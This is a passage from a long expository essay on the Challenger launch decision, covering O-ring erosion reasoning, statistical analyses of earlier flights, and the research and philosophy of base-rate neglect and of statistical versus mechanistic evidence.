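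The other main reason was a "safety factor of three". On the January 1985 flight, hot gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.038 inches. In tests, a ring had still sealed after Thiokol cut 0.125 inches out of it. The managers concluded that erosion could be three times as deep as on that flight without causing a leak.

Feynman called this a strange use of the term "safety factor." A bridge built to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three, which allows for heavier loads or weak materials. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Thiokol had not designed the O-rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant the joint was not working as intended. Nobody understood the erosion well enough to be sure it would not be three times deeper on the next flight.

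Officials also relied on a mathematical model of the erosion. Its makers calculated how much heat a jet of gas would deliver to the ring and assumed that the depth of erosion varied as the 0.58 power of that heat, so doubling the heat would deepen the erosion by about 50%. The exponent came from a curve fitted to data on a similar material. Feynman noted that some measurements were twice the fitted value and others half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not be surprising. Doubling the erosion from 0.038 to 0.076 inches would cut the margin from a factor of 3.3 to 1.6, even without allowing for variation in the strength of the jet, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty.

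Erosion had already exceeded the tested limit. The nozzle joint that prompted Boisjoly's memo had lost 0.171 inches of its primary ring. Officials attributed this to faulty installation of the ring and a leak check at too low a pressure, and nozzle joints had a different design with a more dependable secondary ring. Still, this recent erosion was more than four times as deep as on the January 1985 flight.

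The margin also did not cover the engineers' fear that a cold ring would not seal in the first place. It applied only to a ring that had already sealed, which could lose some rubber and still hold.

The teleconference is hard to reconcile with the claim that organisations act on mechanisms and ignore statistics. The engineers had a detailed mechanism and lost the argument partly because they could not quantify it. NASA had relied on engineering judgement to defend its view of booster risk, yet its managers wanted data when the booster engineers offered their own judgement. The managers demanded less evidence for the mechanism that favoured a launch, in which a secondary ring would seal the joint, although nobody had measured how reliably it would do so when the joint was cold and rotating.

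### The dispute over the burden of proof

Boisjoly believed that NASA had reversed its usual rule. He told the Presidential Commission that contractors normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was not. Lund said the same, testifying that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He was used to defending Thiokol's readiness to fly, and he realised only days later that the roles had switched.

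At the hearing, Feynman pointed out that Boisjoly could not have proved that cold would make all the seals fail. Challenger had six field joints, three on each booster, and five of them held despite the cold.

Others on the call remembered an ordinary technical discussion. Hardy testified that it was much like earlier flight readiness discussions and that nobody had been prevented from speaking. He also said that no one in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, thought the call had been much like a normal readiness review. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, since Kilminster had asked for the break himself. Mason said that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him.

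These witnesses all had reputations to protect, and they were describing the tone of a meeting after the launch that followed it had killed seven people, so the meeting's outcome is better evidence than their memories. Thiokol finally called the temperature data "not conclusive" and recommended a launch. The people who wanted to wait therefore bore the burden of proof that night. It is harder to establish whether this departed from NASA's normal practice. The commission found that Thiokol's management had changed its position "at the urging of Marshall", against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

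The officials responsible for the final launch decision never considered the warning. Mulloy believed the issue belonged to his level of management and had been resolved, and he did not mention it when he spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit, although hindsight may have influenced his answer.

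### What the 23 earlier flights could have shown

The engineers compared two flights, but the shuttle had flown 24 times. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of those flights, so someone could have compared the temperature with the condition of the O-rings across all of them.

On seven of the 23 flights, inspectors had found erosion or blow-by in a field joint. The joint temperatures on those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Damage had occurred on both cold and warm days, so anyone who looked only at these flights could easily conclude that temperature mattered little.

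The link between temperature and damage is clearer when the 16 flights without damage are included, because all of them had taken place at 66°F or above. The shuttle had suffered damage on all four flights below that temperature, but on only three of the 19 others. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250.

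To estimate the risk at a particular temperature, statisticians can use logistic regression. A straight line through the damage rates would eventually predict probabilities above 100% or below zero. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the line to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, published after the accident, applies the method to erosion of the primary O-rings. With the leak check at the pressure NASA was using by 1986, the fitted equation is:

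ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

Here p is the probability that the primary ring in any one field joint will erode, and t is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The statisticians chose the coefficients that made the observed pattern of damage most probable. Each drop of ten degrees multiplies the odds of erosion by about 5.5, which gives the following predictions:

| Joint temperature | Chance that a given primary ring erodes | Expected number eroded out of six |
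|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 1% | 0.07 |
| 60°F | 13% | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 33% | 2 |
| 31°F | 95% | 5.7 |

Erosion of the primary ring alone did not destroy a shuttle, so the National Academies' analysts had to estimate the later steps as well. Gas had blown past the primary ring in 7 of 24 cases of erosion, and in two of those seven it had also eroded the secondary ring. Multiplying these rates by the 0.95 probability of primary ring erosion (0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286) gives about an 8% chance per joint that hot gas would erode the secondary ring, or roughly 39% for at least one of the six joints. No secondary ring had ever failed, so the analysts could not estimate the probability of the last step from flight records and left it open. Assuming a one in four chance that an eroded secondary ring would fail, they put the risk of a field joint failure between 1% and 12%. They presented these calculations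 only as an illustration of the method.

Three statisticians published a fuller analysis of the same 23 flights in 1989. They used logistic regression to model both the number of damaged joints per flight and whether a flight had any damage, and found strong evidence of a temperature effect either way. They estimated that at 31°F, the joint temperature at launch, the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13%. Waiting until the joints were at 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%, which is still 2,000 times NASA's official figure for the boosters.

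These estimates depend on a large extrapolation. The 23 flights covered temperatures from 53 to 81°F, and Challenger's joints were at 31°F, 22 degrees below that range. The flight records could not show whether the odds of damage kept rising at the same rate below 53°F, rose faster or levelled off. The National Academies' 90% interval for the chance of erosion in a single ring at 31°F runs from about 50% to nearly 100%, and it assumes that the equation still holds at that temperature.

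The mechanism helps to fill that gap because rubber keeps stiffening as it gets colder, which gave the engineers a physical reason to expect the trend to continue below 53°F. The flight records could have helped them answer the objection about the 75°F flight, since only three of the 19 warm flights, including that one, had damage. Nobody combined the two kinds of evidence before the launch.

### Would a graph have stopped the launch?

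Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual display of data, later blamed the engineers for this failure. Their 13 charts for NASA gave the temperatures of only two of the 24 flights, both of which had O-ring damage. Tufte plotted damage against temperature for all the flights, with a score for the total damage on each, and claimed that if the engineers had shown this scatterplot, "no one would have dared" to launch in such cold.

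Boisjoly and three co-authors replied that the engineers could not have drawn it. They knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data that might explain the damage, but he had received nothing.

Air temperature at launch would have been a poor substitute for O-ring temperature. The air was 64°F when the January 1985 flight took off, but the shuttle had stood through days of severe cold and its O-rings had warmed only to about 53°F. A graph of air temperatures would have put this flight, the most worrying one, close to many flights that had no damage. The reply accuses Tufte of mixing air and O-ring temperatures, although the National Academies' version of the data lists all the temperatures as joint temperatures.

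Boisjoly and his co-authors also thought that Tufte had plotted the wrong thing. Tufte's score combined erosion, heating and blow-by, while the engineers were worried about rings that did not seal. The engineers had argued in August 1985 that the joint was dangerous at any temperature, and NASA had decided to keep flying while Thiokol redesigned it. On the eve of the launch, the engineers argued more narrowly that nobody should fly so far outside their experience.

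Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the missing temperatures are a strong answer to the charge that the engineers had the evidence and failed to show it. Tufte was right that the flights without damage mattered, as later regressions confirmed, but his claim about what the managers would have done is much weaker. They had already accepted that cold would let more gas past the primary ring, and they recommended a launch because they expected the secondary ring to stop it. A graph of past damage would have given the managers reason to doubt that the temperature data were inconclusive, but they could still have argued that the secondary ring would hold.

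### The glass of ice water

On 11 February 1986, two weeks after the accident, Feynman gave the best-known demonstration of the problem at a televised commission hearing. He squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a small clamp and put it in a glass of ice water. When he took it out and loosened the clamp, the rubber did not spring back for several seconds.

The experiment was a simpler version of the one Thompson had done with his plates a year earlier. It had no hot gas or rotating joint, and it didn't show how likely a leak was. The engineers had given NASA more information the night before the launch, including a table of how O-rings recovered at different temperatures and an explanation of how the joint would open. But Feynman's audience knew that a shuttle had been lost on a cold morning and wanted to know why, so a plausible cause was enough. Thompson and Boisjoly, by contrast, had been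 trying to convince managers who had seen all 24 earlier flights return safely.

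## The view that people wrongly discount statistics without a causal story

NASA's managers dismissed the booster failure rates without finding a mistake in them. By then, psychologists had studied similar behavior for more than ten years, using much simpler numbers. They had found that people who use a base rate sensibly when they have no other information often ignore it once they hear evidence about the particular case, especially if the base rate doesn't suggest a cause. If managers share this tendency, they may ignore an accurate failure rate because it doesn't tell them why failures happen.

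### The taxicab problem

In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a puzzle they had first used in the early 1970s. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and when the court tests him in similar conditions, he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

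If a Blue cab is as likely as a Green one to cause an accident, Blue cabs would cause 15 of every 100 such accidents, and the witness would correctly identify the cab as Blue in 12 of them. Green cabs would cause the other 85, and he would mistake the cab for a Blue one in 17 of those. He would therefore say "Blue" 29 times and be right in 12 of them, or 41%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

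odds that the cab was Blue = (15/85) × (80/20) = 12/17

The first fraction is the base-rate odds, before the witness speaks. The second is how often he says "Blue" when the cab is Blue, divided by how often he says it when the cab is Green. Odds of 12 to 17 mean a probability of 12/29, or 41%, that the cab was Blue, so it was probably Green despite what he said.

Most people give a much higher figure. Tversky and Kahneman found that the median answer was typically 80%, which was also the most common answer. This matches the witness's accuracy and ignores how few cabs are Blue. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave 52 people a version of the puzzle with the colours swapped. Of these, 36% answered 80%, and only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%.

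People do understand the base rate. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%. Bar-Hillel also showed that people can combine two uncertain pieces of evidence. She gave 27 people a version with two witnesses who disagreed, one right 80% of the time and the other 70%. Fourteen still ignored the numbers of cabs and answered 55%, midway between the figures that the two witnesses implied separately.

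Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant. In her account, they rank evidence by how relevant it seems and use only the most relevant. A manager who would rely on a failure rate if he had nothing else might therefore give it no weight once an engineer had assessed his particular machine.

### The same number as a cause

Tversky and Kahneman then changed one fact in the puzzle. The two companies are now about the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents and Blue cabs in 15%. The correct answer is still 41%, but the median answer fell from 80% to 60%. *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1977) reports one such comparison in more detail. Of 69 people who read about the number of cabs, 45% answered 80%. Of 72 people who read about accidents, 18% gave that answer, and their median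 answer was 55%.

They call the share of accidents a causal base rate because it suggests a reason, such as reckless drivers, why any particular Green cab is more likely to have an accident. The share of cabs is an incidental base rate. It makes a Green cab a more likely culprit only because the city has more of them.

Icek Ajzen found the same contrast in experiments published in 1977. He described a student's academic ability and asked people how likely the student was to have passed an exam. Some read that 75% of the class had passed, which suggested an easy exam, and others that 75% had failed, which suggested a hard one. Their average estimates differed by 34 percentage points. Other participants read that a psychologist had deliberately chosen students from the course to interview so that 75% of them had passed, or so that 75% had failed. These averages differed by only 12 points.

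In Ajzen's second experiment, people guessed which of two optional courses a student would choose. They put the chance at 65% for a course that most students had taken and 36% for one that few had taken. When the same proportions instead reflected whom a professor had chosen to interview, the estimates differed by 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Tversky and Kahneman thought the two kinds of base rate should have had roughly equal effects, which is true only if the student came from the group that the psychologist or professor had selected. People who didn't realize the student came from that group had a good reason to ignore its proportions.

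The taxicab puzzle has another possible explanation. The witness describes the actual cab while the base rate describes all cabs, so people may prefer specific evidence, whether or not it is causal. Bar-Hillel tested this with a puzzle in which both figures describe groups. In a population of young adults, 80% are married and 20% are single, and the suicide rate is three times as high among single people. Single people therefore account for (0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or 43%, of suicides. When Tversky and Kahneman gave the puzzle to 65 people, the median answer was 75%, which uses the threefold difference but ignores how few people are single. They then wrote a version with the same arithmetic, in which girls made 80% of suicide attempts but boys' attempts were three times as likely to be fatal. Both figures now described steps towards a death, and the median fell to 50%.

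In another of Bar-Hillel's puzzles, two nearly identical motors drive a pumping station, and one has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a test that is right 80% of the time points to the other motor. The correct probability that this motor is to blame is again 41%, and the median answer from 39 people was 40%. Here the base rate is a machine's repair history, so people naturally take it as information about that machine's condition. But when the same numbers appeared in four other stories, the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%, so a causal base rate does not reliably lead people to the right answer.

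### When a base rate contradicts a belief

By this definition, NASA's managers should have used the rocket counts. A record of rocket failures is more like Ajzen's exam results than the colours of the cabs. It suggests that rockets are hard to make reliable, which would apply to the shuttle's boosters too.

A 1975 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida is closer to what happened at NASA. They told people about an earlier study in which participants sat in separate booths and heard, over an intercom, a man who seemed to be having a seizure and asked for help. None of the 15 participants went to him when he first asked, and six never left their booths. Nisbett and Borgida then showed short filmed interviews with three men who had supposedly taken part, and asked how each had behaved. People who had been told the results made the same predictions as people who hadn't. The men looked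 friendly, so both groups tended to guess that they had helped.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people use a base rate when it fills a gap in what they know, such as how hard an exam was, but neglect it when it contradicts something they already believe. Nisbett and Borgida's participants apparently concluded that the people in the seizure study were unusually callous, so they did not have to conclude that ordinary people often fail to help. In several later studies, people used the base rate again when researchers stressed that the sample was representative.

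NASA's officials explained away the counts of rocket failures in much the same way, by faulting the sample instead of revising their belief. They had a better argument than Nisbett and Borgida's participants, because unmanned rockets really did differ from the shuttle.

People can also use a causal story to protect a belief from new facts. Tversky and Kahneman showed people a psychologist's sketch of a student, Tom W., who had "little sympathy for other people". They then revealed that he was training to teach handicapped children and asked for a brief theory relating his personality to his choice of career. Participants did not generally think such sketches reliable, but only 21% expressed any reservation about this one. Most found a reason why an unsympathetic man would choose that work, such as a need for dominance. The request for a theory may have discouraged doubts. Still, officials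 responded similarly to the badly eroded O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint. They blamed installation and testing errors and kept their view that the joints were safe.

### Asking for a mechanism

The base-rate experiments show which evidence people use when they are given it. In experiments published in 1995, Woo-kyoung Ahn, Charles Kalish, Douglas Medin and Susan Gelman studied which evidence people look for on their own. Participants read about an event, such as a traffic accident, and wrote down what they would ask to find out its cause. They mostly asked questions that would test a possible mechanism, such as whether the driver had been drinking, rather than questions about patterns, such as whether other drivers had crashed that night or whether this driver crashed often.

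In a further experiment, Ahn and her colleagues gave people conflicting evidence about the cause of an event. Each piece of evidence showed an equally strong association between a possible cause and the event, but only some pieces included a mechanism. The pieces with a mechanism influenced people's judgements more.

This preference is partly sensible. Someone who wants to know why a particular car crashed will learn more from the state of its driver than from the accident rate on the road. The audience for Feynman's ice-water demonstration likewise wanted to know why Challenger had failed. Before the launch, however, NASA's managers had to predict whether an accident would happen, and a failure rate is useful for that even if it doesn't explain the cause.

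Causal thinking can also distort predictions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 175 people which was more probable, that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equally probable, because blue eyes are about equally common in both generations. Only 35 people said so, while 106 chose the first. People were more confident when they reasoned from cause to effect, although the evidence was equally good either way. An engineer who reasons from a blocked oil line to a seized bearing may be somewhat overconfident for the same reason.

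### Whether a causal model improves people's statistics

Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum blamed the puzzles more than the people solving them. In a 2007 paper, they argued that people first build a causal model of a situation, then try to fit the numbers into it, and don't know what to do with a number that doesn't fit.

They tested this with a puzzle about breast cancer screening. In one version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and 80% of those women test positive, as do 15% of the women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 149 without it would test positive, so a positive result means roughly a 5% chance of cancer. This version gives no reason why women without cancer test positive. In the causal version, 30% of women have a benign cyst and half of those test positive, so the false positive rate is still 15% but has a stated cause.

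McNair and Feeney (2014) report in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?* that about 45% of Krynski and Tenenbaum's participants solved this puzzle when it mentioned the cysts and about 15% when it didn't. The share of answers that neglected the base rate fell from about 30% to under 10% when the cysts were mentioned. A gain this large would encourage anyone who has to present a failure rate, because it would mean people can use statistics well once they see where each number comes from.

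Later researchers have found smaller gains. In the first of three experiments by McNair and Feeney, participants had to do a second task at the same time, and a causal explanation did not increase the number of correct answers, although it may have reduced neglect of the base rate. The explanation helped in the other two experiments, but fewer people answered correctly than in the original study. McNair and Feeney suggest that some populations may be better at these problems than others.

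Hayes, Newell and Hawkins (2013), in *Causal model and sampling approaches to reducing base rate neglect*, gave the screening puzzle to 100 undergraduates. When the puzzle mentioned the cysts, 24% of the estimates neglected the base rate, compared with 44% when it didn't. But only 12% of all estimates were correct, and mentioning the cysts didn't change that share. It did help students pick the right answer from a list of four. Knowing about the cysts seems to have helped many students see that 80% was too high, but not work out how much lower the answer should be.

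Hayes and colleagues gave another 50 students a tally of how many women had cancer in a sample of women who had tested positive. Their estimates were off by about 17 percentage points on average, compared with 40 for students in the first experiment who had read only the description. Mentioning the cysts as well did not make the estimates significantly more accurate. The tally made the task much easier because it came close to giving the answer, but the result still shows that a well-chosen count can improve people's estimates without offering an explanation.

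The taxicab result has also failed to replicate. Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, tested 337 people online. About half saw a version of the puzzle in which the base rate described cabs, and the rest saw one in which it described accidents. In both groups the median answer was 75%, and 80% was by far the most common answer. Sloman also asked each person which facts in the puzzle affected which others. When the taxicab question came first, the median answer was 46% to 50% among people who connected both the base rate and the witness to the answer, and 80% among those who connected only the witness.

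This suggests that people's own beliefs about what matters predict their answers better than the wording of the puzzle does. However, Sloman asked participants whether a change in one fact would change their belief about another. Someone could say yes because the fact was relevant evidence, without thinking of it as a cause, and Sloman acknowledges that he had no check on this. His results fit Bar-Hillel's account, in which people use what seems relevant, at least as well as they fit a theory about causes.

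### Believing a probability without acting on it

People misjudged the probability in all these experiments, but Gary Wells showed in 1992 that they can also accept a probability and still refuse to act on it. He described an accident caused by a bus and asked people whether a particular company was liable. In some versions, the evidence was the company's share of the buses on that road. In others, it was specific to the accident, such as testimony from a witness of known reliability. People gave similar probabilities across the versions that the company's bus was responsible, but they rarely found the company liable when the only evidence was its share of the buses. Sloman notes that experienced judges responded as undergraduates did.

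Wells thought people want evidence that depends on what happened. If the bus had belonged to another company, a reliable witness would probably have said so. The company's share of the traffic would be the same whichever bus caused the accident, so the figure doesn't connect the company to the accident, even when it makes the company a likely culprit.

Convincing people that a probability is correct may therefore not be enough to make them act on a warning. A manager could agree that a booster has a 1 in 50 chance of failing and still feel he has no grounds to delay this launch, because the figure would be the same for any booster. Courts, whose verdicts assign blame, may have good reasons for their reluctance to rely on statistics alone, but a manager can delay a launch without anyone having to show that the booster is defective.

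Wells's experiments do not explain why NASA's managers dismissed the rocket counts, because the managers rejected the number itself. The experiments do resemble what happened on the eve of the launch, when Thiokol's managers accepted that the cold would make the O-rings seal more slowly but wanted stronger grounds for stopping that particular flight. But the engineers' evidence was specific and mechanistic, so a dislike of bare statistics cannot be why they lost the argument.

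### What a preference for judgement costs

Preferring evidence about the individual case can make predictions less accurate. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts who had studied each case with those of a simple statistical rule. The studies covered outcomes such as success in training or a return to prison. The rule did as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them.

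William Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2000, covering 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made little difference, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the people they were assessing.

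These studies compare two ways of combining information, which is slightly different from comparing statistics with mechanisms. An expert may have base rates in mind, and a rule may include a symptom chosen because of a causal theory. The rules also came from many past cases with known outcomes, whereas the shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last mission. But the results do undermine the habit of overriding a rate on expert judgement alone, as NASA did when it replaced the boosters' historical failure rate with a much lower assumed one.

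Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people may reject a statistical method even after seeing it do better than a person. In experiments published in 2015, participants could earn money by accurately forecasting outcomes such as how well business students would do, given their admissions data. They chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a person. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, because they had seen its mistakes. This was true even of people who had also watched a human forecaster do worse. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this "algorithm aversion".

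Participants who had not seen the model make errors were often willing to use it, so they had no general objection to statistics. Those who had seen its errors seem to have lost confidence in it more quickly than they would have in a person who made the same mistakes. NASA's chief engineer reasoned similarly when he treated the error in the Apollo estimate as a reason to doubt the booster failure counts.

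### From puzzles to launch decisions

Some of the apparent neglect in the taxicab puzzle may be reasonable doubt. The answer of 41% assumes that Blue and Green cabs are equally likely to hit someone, which isn't stated in the original version. If a Blue cab were twice as likely as a Green one to cause an accident, the correct answer would be 59%. People therefore have some reason to trust the accident version more, because it includes the missing information. But this doubt can't justify an answer of 80%, which would require Blue cabs to be nearly six times as likely as Green ones to cause an accident.

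People also use base rates more often than the best-known results suggest. Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with a victim who had heard an intercom in the cab, and told participants that 80% of one company's cabs and 20% of the other's had intercoms. The arithmetic was the same, and the median answer was 48%, close to the correct 41%. The intercom evidence was less specific than an eyewitness, so participants did not ignore the number of cabs each company had. McNair and Feeney note that people also do better when a puzzle gives counts, such as 8 out of every 10 women, instead of percentages.

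Tversky and Kahneman add that base rates have more influence when people make many predictions in a row than when they treat each case as a special problem. An insurer makes many predictions in a row when it prices thousands of policies. NASA held a separate readiness review for each launch, so it had more reason to treat each one as a special problem.

Most participants in these experiments were students or volunteers with no expertise in the subject. Bar-Hillel's were mainly applicants taking university entrance exams, who probably tried hard but had only about four minutes per question. Professional training does not always help, however. Tversky and Kahneman describe a 1978 study that asked 60 doctors and senior students at Harvard Medical School how likely it was that a person who tested positive for a disease had it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false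 positive rate. The answer is about 2%, assuming the test detects every real case. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95%.

None of these studies tested engineers judging their own machines. Unlike the participants, NASA's managers had years to consider the booster failure rates and heard repeated objections from the review panel. If the managers had merely overlooked the base rate, somebody would have corrected them.

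Bar-Hillel describes an experiment by Don Lyon and Paul Slovic that is closer to NASA's situation. Lyon and Slovic showed people written arguments that only the base rate mattered in a puzzle of this type, that only the specific evidence mattered, and that both did. The last argument was correct, but half the participants chose the specific evidence alone. They had considered the base rate and decided it was irrelevant. NASA's managers did the same when they replied that crewed rockets were different. Whether they were wrong depends on how much that difference should have changed the estimate.

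## The view that a mechanism tells decision-makers something a frequency does not

NASA's managers had a weak case for dismissing the rocket counts, but a manager can have good reasons to want more than a failure rate. A rate doesn't show whether it came from the right past cases, whether this machine differs from them, what would make the machine safer, or whether the danger will be the same under new conditions. An explanation of how the machine would fail can help answer all of these questions.

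### Which past cases to count

Suppose 6% of pumps in hot rooms fail each year, and 1% of pumps with new seals do. Neither figure gives the failure rate for pumps with new seals in hot rooms. If heat causes failures by hardening old seals, that rate should be well below 6%. If the new seals soften in the heat, it could be above 6%.

The plant could estimate the failure rate using only hot-room pumps with new seals, but it may have just ten pump-years of data on them. Even with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate would be about 26%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but this rule does not determine how much reliability to give up for a closer match. A technician who knows how heat affects each type of seal has a better reason for choosing a class.

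The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every interpretation of probability has this problem. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the pump to consider. In Hájek's view, a probability is always relative to some condition, so "the probability that pump 14 will fail" is incomplete until someone states the condition.

Mechanistic evidence has the same difficulty. If bearings seized after 30 of 40 oil-line blockages, the 75% rate may not apply to a partial blockage or a different oil. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) notes that the problem arguably arises even for an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time, since that figure also comes from a group of cases.

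*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone predicts many cases together, although they can't solve it for a single case. A company with thousands of pumps can check which features are associated with failure and whether its forecasts are accurate for each group of pumps. NASA had only a handful of shuttles, so it had little chance to do this.

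Doubt about which reference class applies, such as NASA's doubt about whether to count unmanned rockets, is a reason to use a range of rates, but it doesn't justify a figure far below all of them.

### Evidence that would be the same either way

Lawyers and philosophers have long debated whether statistics alone can prove guilt. In a well-known example that the legal scholar Charles Nesson gave in 1979, 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard while the other hides in a shed. The only witness is too far away to tell the prisoners apart. If prosecutors charge one of them, the chance that he took part is 96%. Many people would still be reluctant to convict him. If 96% were enough, courts could convict all 25 in separate trials, knowing that one was innocent.

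In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) argues that statistical evidence lacks a causal connection with the act it is used to prove. In one of her examples, a cab forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and six out of ten cabs in town belong to a company called Red Cab. Red Cab is therefore probably responsible, but its share of the cabs neither helps to explain the accident nor results from it. A witness who saw a red cab would provide the missing connection, because the colour of the cab would explain what the witness saw. Evidence that Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening would also provide it, because the party would explain the accident.

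The O-ring warning resembles the evidence about the party, because cold would help cause a leak. The counts of rocket failures are harder to classify. Thomson allows that statistics can have the right causal connection. For example, a company's hiring record may suggest an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the company rejected a particular applicant. The rocket counts may likewise reflect problems with solid rockets that the shuttle's boosters shared.

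Thomson worries that a jury relying on statistics alone would be right only by luck. She wants jurors to believe they have something that guarantees the defendant's guilt, and how confident they must be depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. She doesn't claim that evidence with a causal connection makes guilt more probable. She accepts that people make mistakes about base rates but thinks it "ungenerous" to explain the demand for causal evidence that way. Schmalbeck, in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, a reply in the same journal issue, finds her main argument unconvincing but says he is far from sure she is wrong.

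Even if Thomson is right about trials, her argument doesn't support a manager who wants to ignore a failure rate. In her example, Alfred tells his friend Bert to throw away his five tickets in a 100-ticket lottery because "I know you are going to lose." Bert has a 95% chance of losing, but Alfred isn't entitled to claim that he knows Bert will lose, and Bert could rightly complain even if he lost. An official who tells a crew that a launch is safe because the last 24 were safe makes a similar claim, with far more at stake. By Thomson's reasoning, the official needs the guarantee before calling the launch safe, but an engineer can doubt its safety without one.

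Enoch and his co-authors use the idea of sensitivity to explain the reluctance to rely on statistics, and their explanation is close to Gary Wells's account of the bus cases. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. A verdict based on a fairly reliable witness passes this test, but one based on a bus company's share of the traffic does not.

Enoch and colleagues find the same pattern outside the law. Someone holding a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost, but would know after checking the results in a newspaper, even if the possibility of a misprint left the same one-in-a-million chance that the ticket had won.

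But they don't think courts should give up accuracy for sensitivity. They ask readers which of two legal systems they would want for their children, one that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge or one that drops this requirement but convicts fewer innocent people. They themselves would choose the second, and they call a preference for the first a kind of "fetishism".

One argument for treating statistical evidence with suspicion is that relying on it can weaken the incentive to obey the law. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 people at a stadium event got in without paying. If courts convicted people on that percentage alone, someone outside the stadium would have almost no reason to buy a ticket, since he would face conviction either way. A similar problem could arise in safety. A factory whose insurance premium depends only on the industry's accident rate can't lower the premium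 by fitting better alarms.

A precaution doesn't require the same kind of evidence as a verdict. Enoch and colleagues think that decisions about preventing harm may be among those where statistical evidence raises no suspicion at all. They give the example of avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a questionable record, which doesn't require proof that today's sandwich is bad. Even courts don't always insist on individual evidence. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that they commonly accept purely statistical evidence in lawsuits over harmful substances.

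### Knowing what to change

A mechanism is most clearly useful to someone choosing between precautions. The statisticians later estimated that waiting for warmer weather would have cut Challenger's risk from at least 13% to about 2%, a reduction of about 11 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager thinks losing a shuttle and its crew is as bad as delaying the programme by ten years. He should then be willing to wait up to 0.11 × 10 years, or about 13 months, for a warm day.

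If the risk is 13% but nobody knows why, it will probably be 13% next week too, so waiting achieves nothing. The manager must either decide whether the flight is worth that risk or look for precautions that work whatever the cause, such as an escape system or a smaller crew. Two equal probabilities can therefore justify different decisions. Someone who acts on the risk with a known cause and accepts the unexplained one isn't necessarily neglecting statistics.

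A failure rate is enough to decide on some precautions, because they work regardless of the cause. The explosive charges that Louis Ullian was considering would have worked whatever had sent the shuttle off course, and spare pumps are useful whatever stopped the old ones.

Fixing a known mechanism removes only one source of danger. Better booster joints could not have prevented the foam strike that destroyed Columbia. A manager who has fixed every fault he knows about still needs an overall failure rate to judge how much risk may remain.

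### When conditions change

A mechanism can also show whether a past rate is likely to hold in new conditions. For example, the shuttle's record in warmer weather was a poor guide to a launch at 31°F because rubber stiffens in the cold.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson made a more general claim about medicine in 2007. As Williamson puts it in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, to establish that one thing causes another, researchers normally need to establish both that the two are appropriately correlated and that some mechanism can account for the correlation. Each kind of evidence helps make up for a weakness in the other. Patients who take a drug may die more often only because doctors give it to the sickest people, and evidence of how the drug could kill makes that explanation less likely. A drug may also have a known beneficial effect that some other effect cancels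 out, which researchers can discover by comparing patients' outcomes.

Williamson recognises that the thesis conflicts with evidence-based medicine as doctors now practise it. He argues that his approach better explains how doctors can apply a result from one group of patients to another. A trial measures a drug's effect in the people who took part. To expect the same effect in older patients, or patients with another disease, doctors need some reason to think the drug will work the same way in them.

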